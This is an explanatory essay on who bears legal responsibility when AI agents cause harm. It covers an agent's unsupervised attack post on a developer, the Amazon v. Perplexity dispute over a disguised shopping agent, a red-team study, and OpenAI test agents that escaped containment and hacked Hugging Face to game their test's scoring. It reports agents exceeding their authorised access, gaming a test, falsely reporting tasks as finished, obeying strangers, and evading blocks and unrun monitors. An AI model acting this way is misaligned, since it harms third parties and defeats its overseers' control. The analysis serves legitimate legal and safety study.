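Yao's partial answer is that an operator's liability depends on how much freedom they deliberately gave the agent and how they responded to any signs of trouble. He would also hold deployers liable for giving an agent dangerous powers without safeguards, and this operator was the deployer. But those rules come from ordinary ideas about negligence, and the comparison with contractors adds little to them. The rules may also fail to cover a customer who buys a finished agent from a company and gives it equally sweeping orders.

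The comparison with a human contractor fails because a rule that excuses the contractor's customer still leaves the victim with a contractor to sue, whereas a software agent has no money and cannot be a defendant. A similar problem arose in Roman law, which denied enslaved people legal personhood but allowed them to trade. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master was fully liable for deals made on his direct orders. If he had given the slave a fund to manage, creditors could also claim against him for deals connected with the fund that he had not ordered, but only up to the fund's value.

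### Owners as keepers

The law on animals does not reward owners for failing to watch what their animals do. A victim cannot sue an animal, so they sue its owner or keeper, who sometimes has to pay damages without having been careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which governs such claims in England and Wales. The user would be the agent's keeper and would be strictly liable for harm if they knew that the agent was dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards.

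Under a rule like this, the operator could not gain by reading less, because less supervision would make them more likely to have to pay for an article like the one about Shambaugh. The Act deals with bites and trampled crops, so lawmakers would have to adapt it to cover damage to reputation.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have a broader scheme, also based on animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. They took the idea from medieval England, where the law controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves hunted down.

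| | A person or organisation can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's chatbot for small businesses | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

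The owner of a Pomeranian has to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Pit bulls also need closer regulation. Foxes are mostly left alone, although someone who deliberately releases a malicious model could still be liable.

MJ Rathbun is hard to classify. It was probably at the lower-risk end, since it could damage a reputation but did not run anything as critical as an emergency room. For the first few days nobody could find its owner, which made it a "fox", a lower-risk agent with no identifiable owner. A rule of tolerating foxes would have been little comfort to Shambaugh. When the operator came forward, the agent became more like a "Pomeranian", a lower-risk agent with an identifiable owner, but the operator stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh still had no one to sue.

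So an agent's category can depend on whether its owner wants to be found. Keeper liability therefore needs some way to trace agents, and Shambaugh calls for identification and ownership rules that platforms would have to enforce. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses giving each human a unique identifier and linking their agents' actions to it. Owners could still be anonymous online if, for example, GitHub held their names privately and released them only under a court order.

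### An owner who did not know

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also raises the main objection to its own proposal. An agent may never have done anything dangerous before. If the agent's misbehaviour is rare and random, the owner had no warning and would not be liable under a rule that requires knowledge.

The operator could make this argument fairly well. The agent was supposed to fix bugs, OpenClaw had been widely available for only a couple of weeks, and Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory.

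The Animals Act offers a possible answer because it has separate rules for dangerous species, such as tigers, and other species, such as dogs. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable even if the animal has always been gentle. For other species, the keeper must have known about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* merges these rules and requires knowledge in both cases. If lawmakers treated certain agents like dangerous species, owners could not avoid liability by saying they didn't know their agent was dangerous.

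Putting every agent in that class would be unfair. A traveller who rents a booking assistant should not be treated like someone who keeps a tiger, and a beginner who had to pay for every fault in a product they could not inspect would become a moral crumple zone. Lawmakers could instead classify agents by what they are able to do to other people without approval, such as publishing claims about them or deleting their data. Owners can usually find that out before they start an agent, whereas nobody can reliably judge a model's temperament in advance. This operator did not know that the agent would attack Shambaugh, but they knew that it could publish anything it wrote and that they had told it not to ask first.

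Once the article had appeared, the operator had been warned about the agent, much as a dog owner is warned by a first bite. Even under the narrower rule, they would have had little excuse if the agent had made a second attack during the six days it kept running.

### Whether agents obey their owners

Making keepers pay is easier to justify if they can train and restrain what they keep. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by running OpenClaw agents with e-mail accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and control of their own isolated machines. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some as owners and some as strangers, and many tried to make them misbehave.

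The agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them, including requests that did nothing for the owner, and some agents disclosed private information. They refused other requests that looked openly suspicious, and they resisted several attempts at manipulation. In a later test, a researcher posing as an agent's owner persuaded it to send its contacts fabricated accusations about someone. Agents also sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

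Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The agents were early prototypes, and the people testing them were trying to break them. Even so, the results weaken the comparison with dogs, because a well-trained dog doesn't usually take orders from strangers. They also cast doubt on the operator's plan to supervise MJ Rathbun by reading its blog, since an agent's reports may not match what it did.

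The owner, unlike the victim, chose to let strangers reach the agent and decided what it could do when they did. This is a reason for the owner to pay for the harm even when a stranger talked the agent into it. Some owners will find that harsh, but they could seek to recover the money from the stranger.

Shapira and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that their agents rarely used the scheduling features to work independently and tended to ask humans for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Faults in the software explain part of this. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, told it to schedule nearly everything for itself and kept telling it not to ask. If OpenClaw agents usually wait for guidance, the operator had worked to make MJ Rathbun independent, despite claiming to have done very little.

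### What the operator owed Shambaugh

In his first post, Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to say which model it ran on and what was in its soul file. He wrote that he was not upset, and he did not ask for money. He was asking for something close to what Kiener calls answerability. The operator had a duty to answer, even if the article came as a complete surprise, because they had sent a program to deal with strangers in public and only they could say how they had set it up.

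The operator partly fulfilled it. They published the file and described their instructions, but six days late and in a form nobody could check. Shambaugh thought the apology half-hearted. The operator's wish to stay anonymous was understandable, since they feared a mob and Shambaugh himself withheld clues to their identity to avoid a witch hunt. But they could have told him privately who they were.

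Whether the operator also deserves blame depends on what they knew and could control. They had days to act, unlike Rafaela Vasquez, who had about a second left when she looked up. They could have required approval for posts about named people, read the article, taken it down or switched the agent off. According to a confused comment from the agent's account, an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, but this operator could have withdrawn the agent's access to the blog.

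The operator did not know that the article was coming, but they had arranged things so that they would not know. That was careless, though perhaps only mildly so in the first weeks of a new technology. Their conduct after publication is harder to excuse. The agent told them about the angry reaction, and they could have found the cause by reading the blog they had set up for that purpose. They should then have removed the article and promptly written to Shambaugh. Instead, they told the agent to be more professional.

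The operator had already wronged Shambaugh in a smaller way before the attack, by breaking Matplotlib's rule requiring a human who understood the code. The rule was meant to save the project's volunteers from dealing with unsupervised programs, and they had not agreed to take part in a social experiment. If the operator had followed the rule, a person would have read Shambaugh's reasons for refusing the code, and the matter would probably have ended there.

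## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to send an agent into someone else's service

MJ Rathbun's operator sent an agent to a project whose rules excluded unsupervised programs. Amazon has a similar complaint about the AI company Perplexity and its Comet browser, although Comet's users are Amazon customers who send their agent there to shop.

A user logged in to Amazon can ask Comet's agent, the Assistant, to buy a desk lamp, and it will search and check out using the same links, buttons and forms a person would. The agent doesn't need the shop's cooperation, so people can use it "whether the site wants them to or not", as the blog Educated Guesswork puts it.

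### What Amazon objects to

The dispute began before Comet, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make it hard for customers to return goods. It agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent shopping inside customers' own accounts. Perplexity refused to make the agent identify itself, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

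Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes the alleged disguise. Every browser sends websites a short line of text that identifies it, and Comet sent the same line as Google Chrome. This may be innocent, because Perplexity built Comet on Chrome's underlying open-source code, and some other browsers built on that code send Chrome's line too, but that would not explain the version of Comet that got around the block.

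Amazon wants to know when an agent is shopping, and it wants the right to refuse the agent. The first demand is easier to defend. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product review, and the agent may follow them. Kaba cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to such attacks. A shop that knows which visitors are agents can watch for orders that no customer would place.

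Kaba defends the right to refuse by arguing that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Amazon has since compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Perplexity sees the agent as an extension of the customer. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. It also told the court that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

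The restaurant comparison works better for a company that sells other firms' goods under its own name than for a customer's helper. Restaurants don't usually ask whether the person collecting a meal is collecting it for a neighbour. Unlike that person, though, a software agent can handle thousands of orders a day and can be tricked by a sentence on a web page. Perplexity's reluctance to disclose its agent is understandable, since a shop that can identify agents can block them or show them worse offers.

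### Who enters the shop

The main law in the case is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney first had to decide whether to bar the agent while the case continued. She relied on a 2016 appeals court decision about Power Ventures, a company that accessed Facebook with Facebook users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals court imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let that person in, even though the friend gave permission.

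On 9 March 2026, Chesney found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there. Eight days later, before the ban took effect, the appeal court put it on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

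The appeal depended on how Comet works. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supports Perplexity, divides Comet into three parts. The browser runs on the user's computer and is the only part that communicates with Amazon. The Assistant runs inside the browser. Perplexity's AI systems run on the company's servers and determine what the Assistant should do next. To find a lamp, for example, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to those servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

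At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. On 4 August, the three judges rejected that view. They held that exchanging screenshots and instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its federal claim or its claim under a similar California law, and the court lifted the ban.

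The court did not hold that a customer's permission is enough. It decided that Perplexity never entered, so it did not need to ask whether Perplexity had Amazon's authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that their decision created no general law of agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

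The ruling therefore protects Perplexity by treating the user as the person who acts. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law might expose users to criminal liability, but under the ruling users could still face claims for breach of contract.

It would be unfair to blame users for the agent's disguise, because Perplexity chose how the browser identified itself and whether to evade Amazon's block. Users chose only to send the agent. If Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, a Comet user can comply only by not using the Assistant there, and most users will never have read the terms. In this case, who legally counts as having entered Amazon's service is a poor guide to who controlled the conduct Amazon complains about.

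### The position after the appeal

Amazon asked the judges to reconsider. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises Amazon's argument that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents. That is partly true, since a shop can see suspicious orders across many accounts. But a shop can only block the agent, while Perplexity can change what it does. The court refused Amazon's request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

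Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, where the case continues. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted. The August decision covers only the facts then before the judges, so it would protect Perplexity much less if the judges' description of those servers turned out to be wrong.

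Amazon also began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who used Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

For now, an owner's permission protects the developer of a browser like Comet from one kind of claim, but it does not require a shop to give the browser access.

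### Whom a hosted agent works for

The August ruling depends on where the browser runs. When Perplexity placed orders through its own Amazon accounts in 2024, it was plainly dealing with Amazon directly. With Comet, the user's computer accesses Amazon. Many agents fall between these cases. They run a browser on the developer's servers and log in to the customer's account from there. Their developers cannot simply rely on the Comet decision, because their own computers contact the store.

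Goldman mentions two older cases that support different conclusions. In the *Cablevision* case, the court held that customers who recorded television programmes on the company's machines made the copies themselves, because they pressed the button. Ticketmaster, however, won a case against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG kept helping the brokers after handing over the software, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He expects courts to examine how much a developer does for its users, and says the line at which the developer becomes the legally relevant actor is "currently invisible".

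Where the browser runs seems a poor basis for dividing responsibility between the user and the company that provides the agent. A traveller who asks for a flight to Lisbon doesn't know or care whose computer loads the airline's page. It makes more sense to treat the agent as acting for the traveller in the purchase, and to hold the company responsible for how the agent accesses the site and identifies itself.

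The law generally requires a human agent to put the client first, so an estate agent who takes a secret payment from a buyer may have to give it up to the seller. A tool has no such duty, so if the law treats software agents as tools, any duty of loyalty has to fall on the company that runs them.

Suppose the Lisbon assistant finds the same ticket for €160 on the airline's website and €168 on a travel site that pays the assistant's developer a 5% commission. If it picks the travel site, the traveller pays €8 more and the developer earns €8.40. The traveller will probably never notice, because the ticket is the right one and the price looks reasonable. The only reason recorded in the log might be that the seller was reliable.

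Amazon has not shown that Perplexity steers purchases like this, and Amazon's own pages are not neutral, since it sells advertising on them. Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, but a customer may want an agent for that reason. In *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) lists how money will change hands among the unsettled questions about shopping agents. If sellers pay developers for customers, users will need to see before they buy both the commission and the cheaper offers the agent passed over.

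A hosted agent can also collect information for its developer. Even according to the brief supporting Perplexity, the Assistant may send relevant browsing history to the company's servers. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that Perplexity faced a class action in November 2026 over whether Comet's setting for access to that history works. If it doesn't, users have been relying on a setting that doesn't limit access to their history.

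### A signed order with a spending cap

HaystackID points out that records of what an agent did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the provider's systems. If a purchase is disputed, the most important evidence is what the owner allowed, and signed delegation records that in a document all parties can check.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, calls such documents mandates. If the traveller wants the assistant to buy a ticket while they are asleep, the process goes roughly like this:

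1. The assistant writes down the request as it understands it: one refundable ticket to Lisbon on Friday, for no more than €180, with permission expiring at midnight on Thursday.
2. The traveller reads this on their phone and approves it. The phone signs it with a secret key, producing a code that depends on both the key and the exact wording.
3. The assistant finds a ticket for €168 and presents the signed mandate to the seller.
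4. The seller uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed €180 to €1,800, the check fails. The seller also confirms that the permission is still valid and that the ticket meets its conditions.
5. The seller signs the order, which fixes the price and terms. If it has doubts, it can ask the traveller to confirm.
6. The card company receives a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the traveller was present. It then approves or refuses the payment.
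7. The signed documents remain as a record, so that anyone settling a dispute can compare what the traveller allowed with what the assistant bought.

The card company or another central service also has to make sure that the assistant uses the mandate only once, because an airline cannot see what other airlines have sold. If the assistant presented the same mandate to two airlines, each could sell a €168 ticket within the limit, and the traveller would owe €336.

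*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes something similar for tasks other than payments, using three digital credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The agent's credential would give Amazon the disclosure it asked Perplexity for, and the record of permissions would show that a real customer had sent the agent.

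### What the signature proves

A valid mandate is good evidence that someone using the traveller's key authorised a purchase on those terms, though that person could be a thief who has the phone and its passcode. If the assistant buys a €400 ticket, the traveller can use the mandate to show that it exceeded its authority, and a seller who checked the mandate can hardly claim to have believed the purchase was authorised. The Davos businessman could have used the same check before relying on the agent's apparent authority.

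The signature does not prove that the traveller understood the mandate. A request to sign is a kind of approval prompt, and people who approve commands without reading them may sign mandates the same way. The assistant also writes the mandate. If the traveller asked for a flight from the nearest airport and the assistant left that out, the signature would make the omission look like the traveller's decision. A developer could then use the record to shift the blame for its software's mistake.

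The mandate also does not prove that the agent chose well. A refundable €168 ticket for 5:50 a.m. from an airport two hours away meets every condition in the example, and so does a ticket bought through the travel site when the airline sells the same one for €160. A spending cap limits how much a disloyal agent can cost its owner, but any purchase below the cap looks equally proper in the record.

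Mandates also leave the seller free to refuse an agent. Amazon could verify a customer's signature, confirm the spending limit and still turn the agent away. It could also accept mandates only from developers that pay for access, so the customer's choice of agent would depend on a deal between two companies.

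## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, where the developer was the owner

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. No customer had sent them, unlike the agents in the unresolved dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over who is responsible when a customer's agent enters a shop. OpenAI had trained the agents' models, put the agents to work and was the only party they worked for, so it was their developer, deployer and owner.

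### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting a known weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that such tests show what a model can do and which safeguards it will need. OpenAI ran this test without some of the safeguards in its public products, because a model that refused to hack would score badly even if it were capable of hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

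Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Agents that got stuck kept looking for other ways to pass, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

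Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they copied some private data and four private collections of code.

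They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would reject any code obtained in the wrong way, so they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how this check worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in finding solutions. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

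Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important without their noting it. A more serious limit, for questions of blame, is that their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. In Tempe, the NTSB could examine Uber's decisions. Here, most of the evidence about what the company knew comes from the company:

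| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Start leaving one another messages during training, and reach the internet | One team sees some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | Exchange messages and explore the internal network during an ExploitGym run | An alert leads staff to the run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overload a shared internal service, which fails | Finds that the service has an intruder, repairs it and resumes testing |
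| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reach the internet again and attack Hugging Face | Does not notice the attack |
| 16–17 July | Are still active in OpenAI's own systems | Learns that an unknown attacker has broken into Hugging Face, and asks whether its own data is safe |
| 19–21 July | Take control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Investigates a new alert, stops the tests, connects its agents with the attack and announces this |

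### Which excuses remain

When several firms are behind an agent, as with HubSpot's, each can point to something that another controlled. OpenAI could not, because it chose the test, knew how it had trained the model, and could read the agents' written reasoning and stop them. Of the four powers of control, the only one it clearly lacked was the power to undo what the agents did on another company's computers.

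Also, no user had approved a dangerous command or given a careless order. Yao's distinction between an unauthorised means and a frolic would therefore matter less here, since OpenAI would be responsible either way, as the party that controlled the agents' work or as their developer. California's AB 316 would also bar the company from simply blaming the agents' autonomy.

Until 20 July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it faced something like a "wolf" in the Harvard scheme, even though the agents had an identifiable owner.

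OpenAI can still say that the agents disobeyed, because their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified weakness. But instructions don't reliably control agents, as Jason Lemkin discovered on Replit, and OpenAI had much better reason than he did to know this.

Other organisations also contributed. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake, another company's software had flaws nobody knew about, and Hugging Face had its own weaknesses. A court might consider these facts if it had to divide damages, but none of these organisations decided to run the agents.

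The problem of many hands reappears within OpenAI. In May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages, but the company says the leaders who handled the July failure were unaware of the message board and its significance. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June are easy to blame and could become a moral crumple zone. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm and who can stop a run. This suggests that the rules were unclear in June. If so, the people responsible for them deserve more of the blame than the staff on call that day.

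### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state's two claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with something the public is entitled to, such as safety or clean air. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

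According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists others that the agents allegedly affected, including the RubyGems software library, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

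It is hard to tell how serious most of the 80 incidents were because, according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all of them. The total also doesn't show how many OpenAI knew about before July. An intrusion it discovered in September may be good evidence of a continuing danger, but it does little to show that the company had a warning before the Hugging Face attack.

The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that an exchange with Hugging Face the next day helped confirm the connection. In both accounts, the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this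 as one of the technical report's main revelations.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change its practices. It also wants the company to surrender money it gained through the alleged wrongs and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

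OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Six days after suing, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Whose intent

If 700 people had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

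OpenAI may well have accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense, since it was using the agents as tools by the appeal court's reasoning about Comet's users. But the law also requires intent, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to go there.

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But someone can intend a break-in without malice, as when a student breaks into a university's computers out of curiosity. OpenAI's better defence is that its staff did not intend the access at all.

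The agents' written reasoning comes closer to what a prosecutor would need. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). If a human hacker had written that, it would be almost a confession. But a court cannot convict an agent, and it normally looks to the people who work for a company to decide whether the company had a guilty state of mind.

A legislature could close this gap by treating an agent's reasoning as its owner's, but that would make a company guilty of deliberate hacking that none of its staff wanted. It would also give developers a reason to stop their agents from writing down their reasoning, even though those records are one of the best ways to catch agents misbehaving.

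Prosecutors might instead argue that OpenAI was reckless, meaning that it knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The American statute punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they intentionally accessed it. So the statute fits a company that carelessly releases hundreds of hacking agents less well than it fits a student who guesses a password.

### Carelessness and public danger

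Negligence law avoids this difficulty because it looks at whether OpenAI's people took reasonable care, whatever the agents were trying to do.

It was reasonable to test the models, because developers need to know how well a model can hack before they release it, and they can't find out if safeguards stop it from trying. But a company that removes those safeguards has a greater need for secure containment and for someone to watch the model. Uber's test car at least had a person in the driver's seat, although she was looking down. OpenAI had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The need for an accurate score hardly explains that decision, since a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning does not stop the agent from completing its task.

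OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system after the attack by studying this behaviour, and the July version might have missed it, so the claim is not strong evidence of carelessness. The alert of 27 June is better evidence, because the tools in use at the time had already led staff to the right test.

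Hugging Face might still have trouble recovering its losses. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm, and much of the cost of a break-in is the time staff spend investigating it and repairing the damage.

The state's nuisance claim does not depend on such losses. A city can ask a court to stop a factory from storing explosives unsafely before anyone is hurt, and the city does not have to prove that its owner meant any harm. California similarly argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

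OpenAI has two good answers to this. A public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and most of the public noticed nothing in July. OpenAI can also say that a court has little left to stop, since the company has shut down the model behind most of the attack and now requires monitoring for tests like this one. California's best reply is to point to the longer list of incidents and argue that the danger comes from how OpenAI generally works. Judges may still hesitate to use such an old and flexible claim to supervise AI research, especially when a legislature could write specific rules.

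The Unfair Competition claim is narrower and may be easier to prove. It depends largely on whether OpenAI described its testing truthfully. OpenAI's own report that the monitors were not running would contradict any public claim that it monitored every test. The state would have a harder argument if OpenAI promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

### How exactly OpenAI had to foresee the attack

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Here are three descriptions of what OpenAI might have predicted:

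1. On 11 July, hundreds of agents will break into Hugging Face to learn how a test is scored.
2. Agents that are stuck on a hacking test will get out and break into somebody else's computers in order to cheat.
3. An AI system will do something that its developer does not want.

Nobody could have made the first prediction. If the law required it, developers would almost never be negligent, because a learning agent's exact actions are always hard to predict. Anyone who works with AI could have made the third, so if that were enough, developers would be responsible for nearly everything and negligence would in effect become strict liability.

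Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its details. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit can be liable without foreseeing which tenant would fall, or on which step. The English statement takes the same approach to autonomous systems. But each side can then describe the kind of act in whatever way suits it.

One way to choose between the descriptions is by which would have helped a careful person decide what to do. The second would have given OpenAI good reason to stop the run in June, switch on the monitors and remove tasks that no model had ever solved. Those precautions would have made sense even if nobody had guessed that the agents would choose Hugging Face. The first description adds nothing useful, and the third is too vague to justify any precaution except not building the system.

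California has a good case on the second description. By 5 July, different people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, exchange messages and explore the internal network, and had found an intruder in a shared service. METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

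OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI had chosen the test and trained the models to persist, and some of its staff had already seen the messages. The leaders in July did not know about the messages, but this is a weak excuse, because negligence also covers what a company should have known, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

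The company has a better argument that breaking into another company was a large step from misbehaving inside its own network. Even some specialists did not expect it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, is by one of the three outside investigators. OpenAI had also taken some care by repairing the flaws it knew about before it resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents got out through others. But it had not dealt with the agents' reasons for looking for flaws, since the test still included impossible tasks and the agents were as persistent as before.

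If every major laboratory had identified this problem before July, it was foreseeable, so pointing out that they all have it does little to help OpenAI on that question. It is a better argument about reasonable care, because a court should hesitate to condemn one company for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. But OpenAI could have prevented this attack without making its models perfectly obedient, by keeping the test switched off until someone had understood the June alert. Other laboratories' practice would not settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care either, just as carmakers' usual way of checking on drivers did not settle Tesla's case.

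So this kind of failure was probably foreseeable by the time OpenAI resumed testing, though it is harder to argue that the first signs in May were. That would be enough to hold the company responsible for the attack, and perhaps make it pay for the damage, but not to blame any particular person. Somebody approved the restart, but it is not clear from the published accounts who did, or whether anyone had told them about the message board.

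## Electronic persons, product liability and barred defences

California is relying on old, general laws in its suit against OpenAI, so a judge will have to decide how well they fit an escaped software agent. Legislators can write rules for such cases in advance. Since 2017, they have considered treating an advanced machine as a legal person, treating software as a product, barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and making developers pay for what their models do unintentionally. An invented case helps compare these approaches.

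Anna pays a monthly fee for a software agent and tells it to free up space in her online storage. Her neighbour Paul once gave her access to his family album so she could add pictures of a shared birthday party. The agent finds the album among her folders and permanently deletes all 4,000 photographs without asking, because the company that sells it lets it delete files without approval. Paul's only other copy is on an old laptop with a damaged disk. A specialist charges him €1,500 to recover about half the pictures, and the rest are lost.

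Anna gave a vague instruction, the company chose not to add an approval prompt, and a laboratory trained the model that misidentified the album's owner. Paul had the least control over the agent, although he could have kept a backup.

### An electronic person with its own fund

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules for robots. Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), became famous for suggesting that, in the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This was the last of six options that Parliament wanted the Commission to consider, and the resolution was not binding. Parliament also said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot.

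The other options suggest where an electronic person would get its money. Parliament did not work out how they would fit together, but a combined scheme might run like this:

1. The company enters its robot in a public register under an individual number.
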